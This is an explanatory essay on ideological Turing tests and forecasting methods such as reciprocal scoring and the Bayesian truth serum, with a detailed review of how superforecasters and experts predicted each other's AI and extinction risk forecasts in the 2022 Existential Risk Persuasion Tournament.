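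Well-informed people probably often fail the test even though they understand the other side. A Noahpinion reader who had followed Libresco's contests thought that ignorance of the facts gives away only the weaker entrants. In that reader's view, the stronger entrants all know the other side's arguments, but their emotion, emphasis and style can still give them away. For example, an economist might know every argument for short AI timelines and still write "rapid self-improvement" where people in that camp would say "takeoff". Judges who noticed this would be right that the economist isn't in that camp, but it wouldn't show that the economist misunderstands the camp's views.

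An organizer can reduce this problem by having someone rewrite all the entries in the same plain style, but that can remove evidence, because style sometimes shows how well a writer has understood the other side. One writer in Brand's study, asked to speak for people who refuse vaccines, described "one of those idiots" who expect to become magnetic. The contempt suggested that the writer hadn't tried very hard to see the matter as a refuser would, but the raters never saw it because the researchers had changed the passage to a plain first-person statement. It may be better to leave the essays alone and ask judges both whether the writer is a member of their group and whether the reasoning is what they themselves would give. An entrant who gets a "no" to the first question and a "yes" to the second knows the group's arguments but didn't pass as a member.

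Some positions are also easier to imitate than others. Another of Smith's readers observed that a UFO enthusiast can pass as a skeptic by saying there has never been any good evidence, while a skeptic posing as an enthusiast has to know specific and fairly arbitrary explanations. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of AI timelines. Saying that technology always takes longer to spread than its inventors expect makes an imitator partly convincing as a long-timeline forecaster, but passing as someone with a detailed model of AI research speeding itself up requires study. Higher scores for short-timeline entrants therefore wouldn't necessarily show that they understood their opponents better.

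Disagreement within a camp, which Somin encountered when he imitated a liberal, can also make a faithful imitation fail. An entrant who emphasizes the slow spread of technology may lose the votes of judges who expect long timelines because of the need for new data. Combining the two views might win more votes, even if no real forecaster holds the combined view. The simplest remedy is to name the view in the instructions and choose judges who hold it.

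### Understanding as seeing why a view appeals

Hannon (2020), in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, offers a philosophical account of what a mimic like Smith would be missing. He calls it empathetic understanding, which means, roughly, seeing why a view looks reasonable to the person who holds it. Hannon argues that political discussion is valuable because it helps people reach this understanding, whereas many philosophers defend it because it helps citizens find the truth. He considers empathetic understanding an intellectual good in its own right, although truth isn't its main goal. EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test* cites the paper for the test's other name, the political Turing test.

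Suppose Dev, the invented forecaster with short timelines, explains Clara's point about slow feedback in fields like medicine so well that everyone in her long-timelines camp votes for him. He might still be baffled that an intelligent person would give that point so much weight. He would then have correct beliefs about what Clara thinks but lack the understanding Hannon describes. An essay contest would have trouble detecting this.

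Hannon's account also separates understanding the other side from judging accurately, which Caplan treated as one when he called passing a sign of objectivity and wisdom. If Dev came to see why slow feedback looks so important to Clara, he would understand her better, but his own forecast might be no more accurate. That is enough for people who value mutual understanding for its own sake, but forecasters mostly want it in the hope of improving their forecasts, and none of these experiments tested whether it does.

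### When the disagreement is about a number

In a dispute over abortion or Brexit, a person's reasons usually show which side they are on. Forecasters in different camps, however, often accept the same reasons but weigh them differently, and those weights are hard to convey in ordinary prose.

Suppose Dev, writing as a member of Clara's camp, calls slow feedback "strong evidence" against AI beating experts at everything by 2035, and that everyone would give that outcome a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, if they left feedback aside. A forecaster who takes "strong evidence" to mean dividing the odds by 3 ends up at 25%, while one who takes it to mean dividing them by 20 ends up at about 5%. Both could sincerely write Dev's sentence, so Clara's camp could accept his essay without noticing that he had the wrong number in mind. He could therefore pass the test while being badly wrong about how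 confident his opponents are, since the distance between 5% and 25% in log odds is about the same as between 25% and 69%.

Requiring a number in each essay would help only a little, because Dev can look up the camp's published forecast and copy it. Asking what the camp would forecast if slow feedback turned out not to matter would reveal more. Clara would go from 5% back up to 50%. If Dev wrote 10%, he would have shown that he knew the argument and the number, but not that the argument was the main reason for the number.

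## Predicting the other side's numbers

An essay contest leaves the numbers vague, but an organizer can also ask for them directly. For instance, Dev predicts the median probability that Clara's camp would give to AI beating experts at everything by 2035. The members of that camp then write down their own forecasts, and the organizer compares their median with Dev's prediction. Nobody has to judge Dev's prose, so he can't pass by sounding right.

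This exercise grew out of a method for rewarding good answers to questions that nobody can check. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. Its experiments covered COVID-19, markets and the weather, not AI risk or AI timelines, though the Forecasting Research Institute used the method in its 2022 tournament.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

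Forecasting tournaments usually reward people with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. The Brier score, for example, depends on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. These rules can't be applied until the outcome is known. The number of people pandemics will kill over the next century won't be known in time to reward forecasters, and the number of lives a policy would have saved will never be observed.

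Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the outcome, so the organizer can pay prizes within days. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two groups that have no contact, and asks both groups the same question. Each person's prize shrinks with the squared distance between their answer and the other group's median. If that median is 300 million deaths, an answer of 500 million is twice as far off as 400 million and reduces the prize by four times as much. Karger and colleagues chose the median over the mean so that a few extreme answers wouldn't move the target.

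The obvious worry is that this pays people to agree, whether or not they are right. Karger and colleagues illustrate it with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They can't see each other's answers, and they win a large prize only if all three match. This game has three simple equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody can win more by changing only their own answer:

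- All three say 0.
- All three say 100 million.
- All three say 500 million.

The organizer wants the third outcome but can't reward it directly, because they don't know that 500 million is the careful answer.

To rule out the other two, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the careful work and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does. They also assume that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer, and that the prize is worth the effort. Bob then knows that 0 can't match Anna's answer, so he has to do the modeling if he wants to win.

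The careful outcome is the only one in which anybody wins, but it is not strictly the only equilibrium left, contrary to what Karger and colleagues conclude. If Bob expects Charlie to say 0, the three answers won't match no matter what Bob does, so he may as well save the effort and say 0 too. A single careful forecaster also achieves little once the prize depends on a median. If Anna is the only careful member of a team of 50 and the rest say 0, the median is 0, so the other team should predict 0. The method therefore needs forecasters to believe that most of the other team is working carefully, which makes it depend heavily on whom the organizer recruits.

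Their more general model assumes that every forecaster cares at least a little about the truth. Call the true value θ, a forecaster's answer f, and the average of the other forecasters' answers f̄. The forecaster loses α(f − θ)² for being wrong and π(f − f̄)² for being far from the others, where α stands for how much she cares about the truth and π for the size of the prize. She also pays a cost for whatever effort she puts in. Her best answer is then a weighted average:

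f = [α × (her estimate of θ) + π × (her estimate of f̄)] / (α + π)

If everyone has independent and unbiased evidence, she has no reason to expect the others' average to be above or below her own estimate. Both terms then equal that estimate, so she reports it. A bigger prize gives her more reason to collect better evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander describes the honest answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

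### Four ways it can fail

Karger and colleagues admit that the method is not "knave-proof". A forecaster may think the other team is too optimistic about pandemics and adjust her answer to match. Karger and colleagues would prevent this by recruiting only people with strong records on many kinds of question, such as superforecasters, since there is little reason to expect them to be biased in either direction.

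A forecaster may also leave out something that only she knows. Suppose she has read an important article in an obscure language. If the other team hasn't seen it, using it will only move her prediction further from their median. The proposed remedy is large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the median won't move unless whoever finds the article also persuades the rest. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 such methods, Lehmann (2024) is also unsure whether experts would share private information under this one.

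Laziness is harder to police. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to the team's discussion, and having outside judges reward the best written reasoning. Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number. The remedies for such collusion are to keep team membership anonymous, to monitor how people reach their answers, and to use more than two teams or compare each person with randomly chosen members of the other teams.

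### Does it produce accurate forecasts?

Karger and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost with reciprocal scoring by using it on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021, 1,284 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, forecast ten quantities for June 30, including new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. This count excludes 195 others who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. For each quantity, participants gave a middle estimate and four other numbers to show how uncertain they were.

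The experimenters randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In the first group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to what happened. In the second, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. In the control group, the winners were chosen at random.

The table gives the median person's error in each group, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower numbers are better. The control group's mean is zero by construction, but its median is below zero because a few people with very large errors pull the mean up.

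| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across all five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Proper scoring rule | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimate, which was the main measure, people who predicted the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) did about as well as people who predicted reality (the proper scoring rule), and both groups beat the control group. Across all five numbers, reciprocal scoring improved forecasts about two-thirds as much as the proper scoring rule did, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The two groups with an incentive also spent longer on the survey, with a median of 41 minutes under the proper scoring rule and 44 under reciprocal scoring, compared with 37 in the control group.

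The estimate that reciprocal scoring works about as well as the proper scoring rule is imprecise. If the reported standard errors of 0.05 are correct, the 95% interval for the 0.01 difference on the main measure runs from roughly −0.13 to +0.15. The proper scoring rule's advantage over no incentive was 0.19, so reciprocal scoring might be slightly better than the usual method, or it might lose a good part of that benefit.

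The prize for matching the superforecasters doesn't seem to have made people any better at it. Karger and colleagues list each group's median forecasts in an appendix. On seven of the ten questions, the group with prizes for predicting reality came closer to the superforecasters' median than the group with prizes for predicting the superforecasters. For instance, both groups expected India to confirm about 120,000 new cases on June 30, while the superforecasters expected about 75,000. Most of the differences between the two groups were small. Participants rewarded for predicting the superforecasters probably gave their own best guess, as the experimenters had hoped, so we can't learn much from the experiment about whether people can work out what a different group thinks.

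Lehmann's related objection is that the participants and the superforecasters weren't predicting each other. The participants, who were recruited from Prolific, may well have assumed that the superforecasters knew much more than they did, in which case predicting the panel's forecasts would have seemed the same as predicting the truth. They would have had less reason to assume this about a group no better at forecasting than they were.

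Two groups did predict each other in a second study. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks, the teams estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill in 2020 and 2021, and how many it would kill if the country immediately adopted each of 13 policies. Eleven were single policies, such as closing schools, and two were bundles. The difference between a team's forecasts with and without a policy is the number of lives the team expected the policy to save.

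The word "immediately" matters because governments are more likely to impose mask mandates when many people are dying. Without that word, a forecaster could expect more deaths in a future with a mandate even if she believes that mandates save lives. Specifying immediate adoption means she doesn't have to guess what would have led the government to act.

The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in much the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for deaths in 2021, for which they considered only five of the policies. Together they ranked a bundle of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order first and a $20 billion vaccine prize last. They estimated that in 2020 the bundle would save more than 40,000 lives and the prize would save none.

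Nobody can check those numbers directly, but the forecasts of deaths without any new policy can be checked, and they show that excellent forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

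In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported numbers that differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average, even though the organizers had made the teams as alike as they could. Seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four had suspected the other team of a bias.

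### Older versions of the idea

Keynes, in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), compared professional investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from 100 photographs. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice, so each reader has to predict the other readers' picks while they are predicting everyone else's. It makes sense for a reader to choose the faces she likes only if she thinks the others are choosing honestly too and have similar taste. Keynes thought players would try to guess "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and that some would go further. But he added that it makes a vast difference to a market whether investors who buy on long-term prospects predominate. Those investors play roughly the role Anna plays in the pandemic game.

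In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people answer a question and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of a panel says AI will beat top experts before 2035, but the geometric average of the panel's predictions for that answer was only 25%. Everyone who gave that answer earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47 points. The answer "later" got 60% instead of the predicted 75%, so the people who gave it lose 0.22 points. Accurate predictions also earn points. People can expect to score better by answering honestly because holding a view is some evidence that others hold it too, so a person should expect their own view to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts.

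That argument holds only if everyone had the same prior beliefs, but Lehmann points to data in which people's priors often differed greatly. He also considers the evidence for such methods sparse and weak. In the experiments meant to test the truth serum, researchers mostly just told people that honesty would earn them the most. This made answers more accurate, but it would presumably have worked with any scoring formula, or none.

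### When the other group is an opposing camp

Reciprocal scoring elicits honest forecasts only if people have no particular reason to think the other group differs from them. An organizer can arrange this by randomly splitting a pool of similar forecasters into two groups. A forecaster's best guess about the other group's forecast is then her own best guess about the outcome, so asking her to predict their forecast elicits her own.

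Dev has good reason to expect Clara's camp to disagree with him. Suppose he gives AI an 80% chance of beating experts by 2035 and expects her camp to say 5%. A prize for matching that camp's forecast lowers his answer. If he cares equally about the truth and the prize, the weighted average above puts his answer at 42.5%, which is neither what he believes nor what he thinks Clara's camp believes.

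Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method works only if each team assumes that the other is trying to find the truth and can't guess its leanings: "The unknowability of priors is critical." They imagine a forecaster who decides that the other team consists of crazy China hawks obsessed with biological war, and who copies the extreme number she expects from them instead of studying the question. This ruins the exercise if its purpose is to estimate the risk of biological war. But predicting the hawks' number is her job if the purpose is to test whether she understands them, and she can then go wrong only if real hawks give a different number.

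To test understanding, the organizer should ask each person for two numbers, their own forecast and their prediction of the other camp's median, and base the prize only on the prediction. Dev can then answer 80% and 5% without compromising on either. The members of Clara's camp should give their own forecasts before hearing any predictions, preferably on questions where they haven't already published a number.

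Karger and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Scoblic and colleagues, who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be able to predict each school's forecasts. The leanings of each school are roughly known, so the difficult part is turning its arguments into probabilities. Dev has to do the same when he tries to work out how much slow feedback lowers Clara's forecast. Scoblic and colleagues also hoped to get closer to the truth, because they assumed that every school is right about something. The exercise can measure knowledge of the schools even if that assumption is wrong.

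A good score also means different things in the two cases. The COVID-19 teams may have agreed because they thought alike, and a member could do well just by reporting her own view. If Dev does this, his prediction will be off by the full size of the disagreement.

### What a good prediction is worth

Intersubjective accuracy is how closely a person's predictions of other people's forecasts match the forecasts those people gave. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such measures a silver standard and accuracy about real outcomes the gold standard. The silver standard is available almost immediately and works on questions that never resolve, but the three researchers would trust it only where it has proved useful, for example by predicting who does well on the gold standard.

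There is some evidence that comparing forecasters with each other can reveal skill. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used such comparisons to estimate each forecaster's expertise without knowing any outcomes. Forecasts combined using those estimates were consistently more accurate than those from other methods across 14 sets of human forecasts. But these comparisons were made within a whole crowd answering the same questions, and a forecaster can resemble the crowd without knowing anything about a camp that disagrees with it.

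People's predictions of each other's forecasts can also help indicate who knows more. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) gives the example of two weather forecasters. The first says there is a 70% chance of rain and expects the second to say 30%. The second does say 30%, but expects the first to say 30% too. The first forecaster seems to know what the second knows and more, so her 70% deserves more weight.

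In the debate over AI timelines, the camp that predicts the other better may not deserve more trust. The weather forecasters differ only in their information, but timeline camps may also weigh the same information differently. One camp may also publish more of its numbers. If Clara's camp publishes a forecast every month and Dev's never does, Dev will win the contest even if he knows no more about AI than Clara does.

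### Measuring the perceived gap

Log odds also measure prediction error better when one side's probability is tiny. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of AI risk, the concerned group ended at a median of 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%. Those are −1.39 and −6.72 in log odds, a gap of 5.34.

Now suppose, as an invented example, that the concerned group predicts the skeptics will say 2%. The log odds of 2% are −3.89. The concerned group therefore perceives a gap of 2.51 between itself and the skeptics, which is 47% of the real one. The general formula, writing L for log odds, is:

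share of the gap perceived = [L(own forecast) − L(prediction)] / [L(own forecast) − L(other side's actual forecast)]

The table applies it to three possible predictions and adds the same calculation in percentage points.

| The concerned group's prediction | Perceived gap in log odds | Share of the real gap | Share in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.51 | 47% | 91% |
| 0.12% (correct) | 5.34 | 100% | 100% |
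| 0.01% | 7.82 | 147% | 101% |

A group that expects the skeptics to say 2% thinks they see a one-in-50 chance of catastrophe, when they see about one in 800. That prediction is about 16 times too high, though all three predictions look nearly right in percentage points.

A share below 100% is a sign of false consensus, the tendency to assume that others think more like oneself than they do. A share above 100% means that people exaggerate how far away the other side is. A negative share means that they think the other side's forecast is higher than their own when it is actually lower, or the reverse. When the two sides nearly agree, the real gap is close to zero and the share becomes meaningless, so it is better to report the error in log odds.

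False consensus in this sense describes only the direction of an error, which could have several causes. The concerned group may be unable to believe that anyone informed would go below 1%. Or people may just avoid tiny probabilities and drift toward the middle of the scale when unsure, which would give the same 2%. Asking the skeptics to predict the concerned group helps to separate these explanations. Skeptics who assume that others think like them will guess too low, say 5% instead of 20%, while those who drift toward the middle will guess too high, say 30%. If each side errs toward its own forecast, the better explanation is that people assume others think like them.

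The way a prize is scored can also produce the error. Suppose a concerned forecaster thinks the skeptics' median is equally likely to be 0.1% or 4%. If the organizer penalizes squared distance in percentage points, her best answer is the average of the two, 2.05%. If the penalty is squared distance in log odds, she should average the log odds, which gives about 0.64%. She knows the same amount about skeptics either way, but she appears to have much more false consensus under the first rule. That rule also gives her little reason to think hard about small numbers, since mistaking 0.12% for 2% adds almost nothing to her penalty.

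Timeline forecasts have the same problem when people predict years. Dev's median is 2029 and Clara's is 2055. Suppose he guesses that hers is 2045. Counting in years, he perceives 16 of the 26 years between them, or 62%. One could also argue for comparing ratios of waiting times, so that the difference between 3 and 6 years from now matters as much as the difference between 15 and 30. On that scale, counting from 2026, he perceives 81% of the gap. He underestimates the gap either way, so an organizer can be more confident about the direction of an error than about its size.

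Asking people to predict their own camp's answers also helps, since people can misjudge their own camp too, as the liberals and conservatives in Graham and colleagues' study did. If Clara's colleagues miss their camp's median by ten years, Dev can hardly be blamed for the same miss, and the organizer learns that the camp's view is less clear than its members thought.

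## What the 2022 tournament found when forecasters predicted each other

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts debated threats to humanity and predicted each other's forecasts. Its findings on those predictions cover the risk of extinction and mass death, from AI and other causes, but not AI timelines.

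### Four stages and several prizes

The tournament came from the research team of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier forecasting contests had identified the superforecasters. In a recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the team asked for explanations good enough to change other people's minds in the right direction.

169 people took part. One of the institute's posts lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and another lists the reverse. The first version is more likely because 78 superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament, which would be a remarkably high response rate for a group of 80.

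Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their answers.
3. The organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone could revise again.
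4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words. The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone answered the ones about existential risk and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as spending on AI.

The organizers could promise prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 because they would still be able to pay them then. For questions about later years, they used reciprocal scoring. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) explains that a participant might give three numbers for the same event: their own forecast, their prediction of what other superforecasters would say, and their prediction of what the experts would say. The organizers also offered bonuses for explanations that persuaded people.

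Participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's, so they had no reason to move their own forecasts toward anyone else's. But reciprocal scoring rewarded only the predictions about other people, so participants had no direct financial reason to think hard about their own forecasts for 2100, except to help them guess what others would conclude.

### The two groups disagreed and stayed that way

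The table gives each group's median forecast at the end of the tournament. For AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in that subject. Extinction included a fall in the world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
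| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

(People sometimes quote the 6% and 1% as forecasts about AI. Karger does so himself at one point in the interview.)

The scale determines which disagreement looks largest. In percentage points, the two groups are almost four times as far apart on an AI catastrophe as on extinction by AI, but in log odds they are slightly further apart on extinction.

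Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from asteroids, solar flares and other natural causes at about 0.004%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was one of his favorite findings because it shows that experts don't give higher numbers than superforecasters for every risk. Clancy instead grouped participants by how much they worried about AI. The most worried third gave a 0.14% chance that natural causes would bring about a catastrophe by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. A person's view of AI has no obvious bearing on natural risks, and Clancy concludes that some people are pessimistic in general and that pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe. These findings can both be true, since Karger was comparing professions and Clancy was comparing individuals.

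*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the tournament's full report, describes large-scale disagreement and "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of argument. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, beliefs converged little even among the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others.

Different timelines seem to explain only a small part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts over AI risk. In the survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had put the chance of AI causing extinction at 0.225%, and they raised their estimate to 1% under that assumption. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The gap in log odds shrank by about a sixth, from 2.20 to 1.84. The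 comparison is rough, because only about two dozen AI experts answered and the survey used a looser definition of extinction than the tournament had. Still, if the two groups had disagreed mainly about whether such AI would arrive in time to do any harm, they should have moved much closer together when told to assume it would.

### People who predicted others well gave lower risks

Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Clancy reports how large the difference was for extinction from any cause by 2100, after the institute had sorted each group into fifths by this skill:

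| | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The forecasts about AI follow the same pattern. The best fifth of superforecasters gave AI a 0.088% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Among experts, the best fifth put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole.

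Clancy takes this as a reason to trust the superforecasters. People who know what others will say plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, and here those people expected less danger. It is one of three reasons he gives for thinking there is about a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are nearer the truth. (He was mainly interested in engineered pandemics, not AI.)

Each fifth contains fewer than twenty people, so the exact figures could easily have been different with other participants. Two reviewers assessed the report for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The Unjournal later used an AI model to compare the report with the version published in a journal. According to The Unjournal's post under the Forecasting Research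 Institute's announcement, the journal version did not add the further statistical measures and inference that the reviewers wanted.

Superforecasters scored higher than experts at predicting other people's forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group, and many of them have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so part of their advantage may come from knowing each other.

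That doesn't explain why the experts had no similar advantage in predicting their own group. Perhaps they weren't really one group, since a specialist in nuclear weapons may know no better than a superforecaster what AI researchers think. Only the superforecasters predicted the other group as well as its own members did.

### What scoring alone could produce

Even if nobody in the tournament had understood anyone else, and everyone had assumed that both groups would agree with them, people whose own forecasts happened to be close to the medians would have scored better. The groups' median forecasts for extinction from any cause were 1% and 6%. The table shows how far off four people making that assumption would have been, averaged over the two groups.

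| Own forecast, used as the prediction for both groups | Miss in percentage points | Miss in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.4% | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 26.5 | 2.8 |

If errors are measured in percentage points, the person at 30% does terribly and the other three do about equally well. A guess about a median of 6% can be at most six points too low, but it can be up to 94 points too high. This score would therefore fill the bottom fifth with people who gave high risks, whether or not they understood others. If errors are measured in log odds, the person at 0.1% comes last.

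Forecasters repeating their own numbers could account for much of the result among experts. If that was all they did, the best scorers should have given risks between the two medians, 1% and 6%. The best fifth of experts gave 1.1%, and the worst fifth gave 32%. The explanation works less well for the superforecasters, whose best fifth gave 0.4%. At least some of them must have predicted that other people would give higher numbers than their own. This is only a rough check, since the scores covered many questions, not just this one.

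A fairer test would compare people who gave the same forecast. If two superforecasters both say 0.4%, and one correctly predicts that the experts will say 6% while the other predicts they will say 1%, their own forecasts can't explain the difference. An organizer could then check whether the better predictors change their minds differently during the debate, or write explanations that the other side finds more accurate.

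The format of the questions may also matter. In a separate survey of the public, people put the risk of extinction at about 5% when they answered in percentages and at about one in 15 million when they answered in odds. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, as an employee of the institute argued in a comment on the announcement. But if answering in odds had lowered some participants' forecasts more than others', the medians would have changed, and so would the list of people who predicted them well.

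### Why people worried about AI overestimated everyone else

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Their own long-range forecasts were also unusually extreme, but their short-range forecasts were not.

Karger and colleagues favor the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, a form of motivated reasoning, and do so more freely when they run less risk of an embarrassing correction. That risk is higher for a forecast about 2024 than for one about 2100, which will almost certainly be resolved too late to embarrass the forecaster. This would also help explain why neither side persuaded the other. We would expect ideal Bayesian reasoners to move closer together after sharing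 their evidence for four months, but not people who were searching for confirmation.

Motivated reasoning may explain the extreme forecasts, but there is a more innocent explanation. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than it was in 2022 would expect little harm by 2030 and a great deal by 2100. The institute also found that the participants most and least concerned about AI risk agreed surprisingly well on the shorter-run questions, as one would expect if they disagreed mainly about what happens after those questions resolve.

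Participants' errors in predicting each other's forecasts are harder to explain by a lack of feedback. The organizers would have the correct answers by the end of October, and money was at stake. If the prospect of being proved wrong makes people more careful, it should have done so here, even when the forecasts they were predicting concerned 2100.

False consensus explains it more directly. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and assumes that others think at least somewhat similarly will overestimate nearly everyone else's forecast. The experts' social circles may have made this worse. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and that takes AI risk unusually seriously, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Someone who mostly discusses AI with people who think it might kill everybody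 might not think to guess a median as low as 0.38%.

But false consensus should affect skeptics too, by making them guess too low. Karger and colleagues single out the worried participants, perhaps partly because skeptics' errors look smaller in percentage points. Suppose a worried expert predicts that superforecasters will put the chance of extinction by AI at 10%, when they say 0.38%, and a skeptic predicts that AI experts will say 0.1%, when they say 3%. The expert is off by nearly ten percentage points and the skeptic by only three, although both are off by about 3.4 in log odds. If the skeptics really did predict the experts correctly, false consensus can't fully explain the results, and it becomes more plausible that the skeptics understood the other side better than it understood them.

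Another possibility is that everyone drew on the same earlier estimates. The background material for the question on AI extinction listed seven, and four of them were exactly 5%. A participant who had no idea what superforecasters thought might reasonably have guessed 5% for them, about thirteen times their actual forecast. The same guess would have been fairly close for the AI experts. This explanation doesn't require participants to have projected their own views onto others, but it doesn't explain why the most worried participants would have relied on the list more than others did.

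### Complaints from the participants

Some participants have offered a simpler reason for the lack of agreement: many of those taking part weren't really arguing. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. One participant there recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Their teammates were about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant kept wishing for calls in which people could examine their assumptions, and couldn't remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread with replies days apart.

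Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He did make progress with one person, who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and he came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this person had similar doubts that never came up.

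A participant on the skeptical side complained in turn that, in his experience, most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with the serious criticisms of their view.

Some participants describe worse problems. One says that the organizers counted him as a superforecaster although he isn't one, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Others remember people who thought an event was more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, or who predicted that fewer than a hundred more humans would ever live. These are memories from a handful of volunteers who felt strongly enough to write about the tournament, and other participants remember good discussions, especially in the later stages.

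Low engagement makes the scores for predicting others harder to interpret. From the second stage onward, participants could see what their teammates thought, and in the last stage they could see other teams' forecasts. Anyone who used those forecasts to revise a prediction would have had an advantage over someone who had stopped logging in, even without reading the arguments. Some of what the institute measured may therefore be diligence rather than understanding of the other side.

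It is less convincing as an explanation of why people continued to disagree, because even the most active participants hardly changed their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in the smaller 2023 follow-up, people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone and still barely converged.

### Whether the better predictors were better forecasters

By the middle of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check forecasts on 38 of the tournament's short-run questions, though not the forecasts for 2100. (It counts 172 questions in all, apparently because it counts each date separately.) *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard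 deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but neither group beat a simple rule that every trend would continue, or even a rule that nothing would change.

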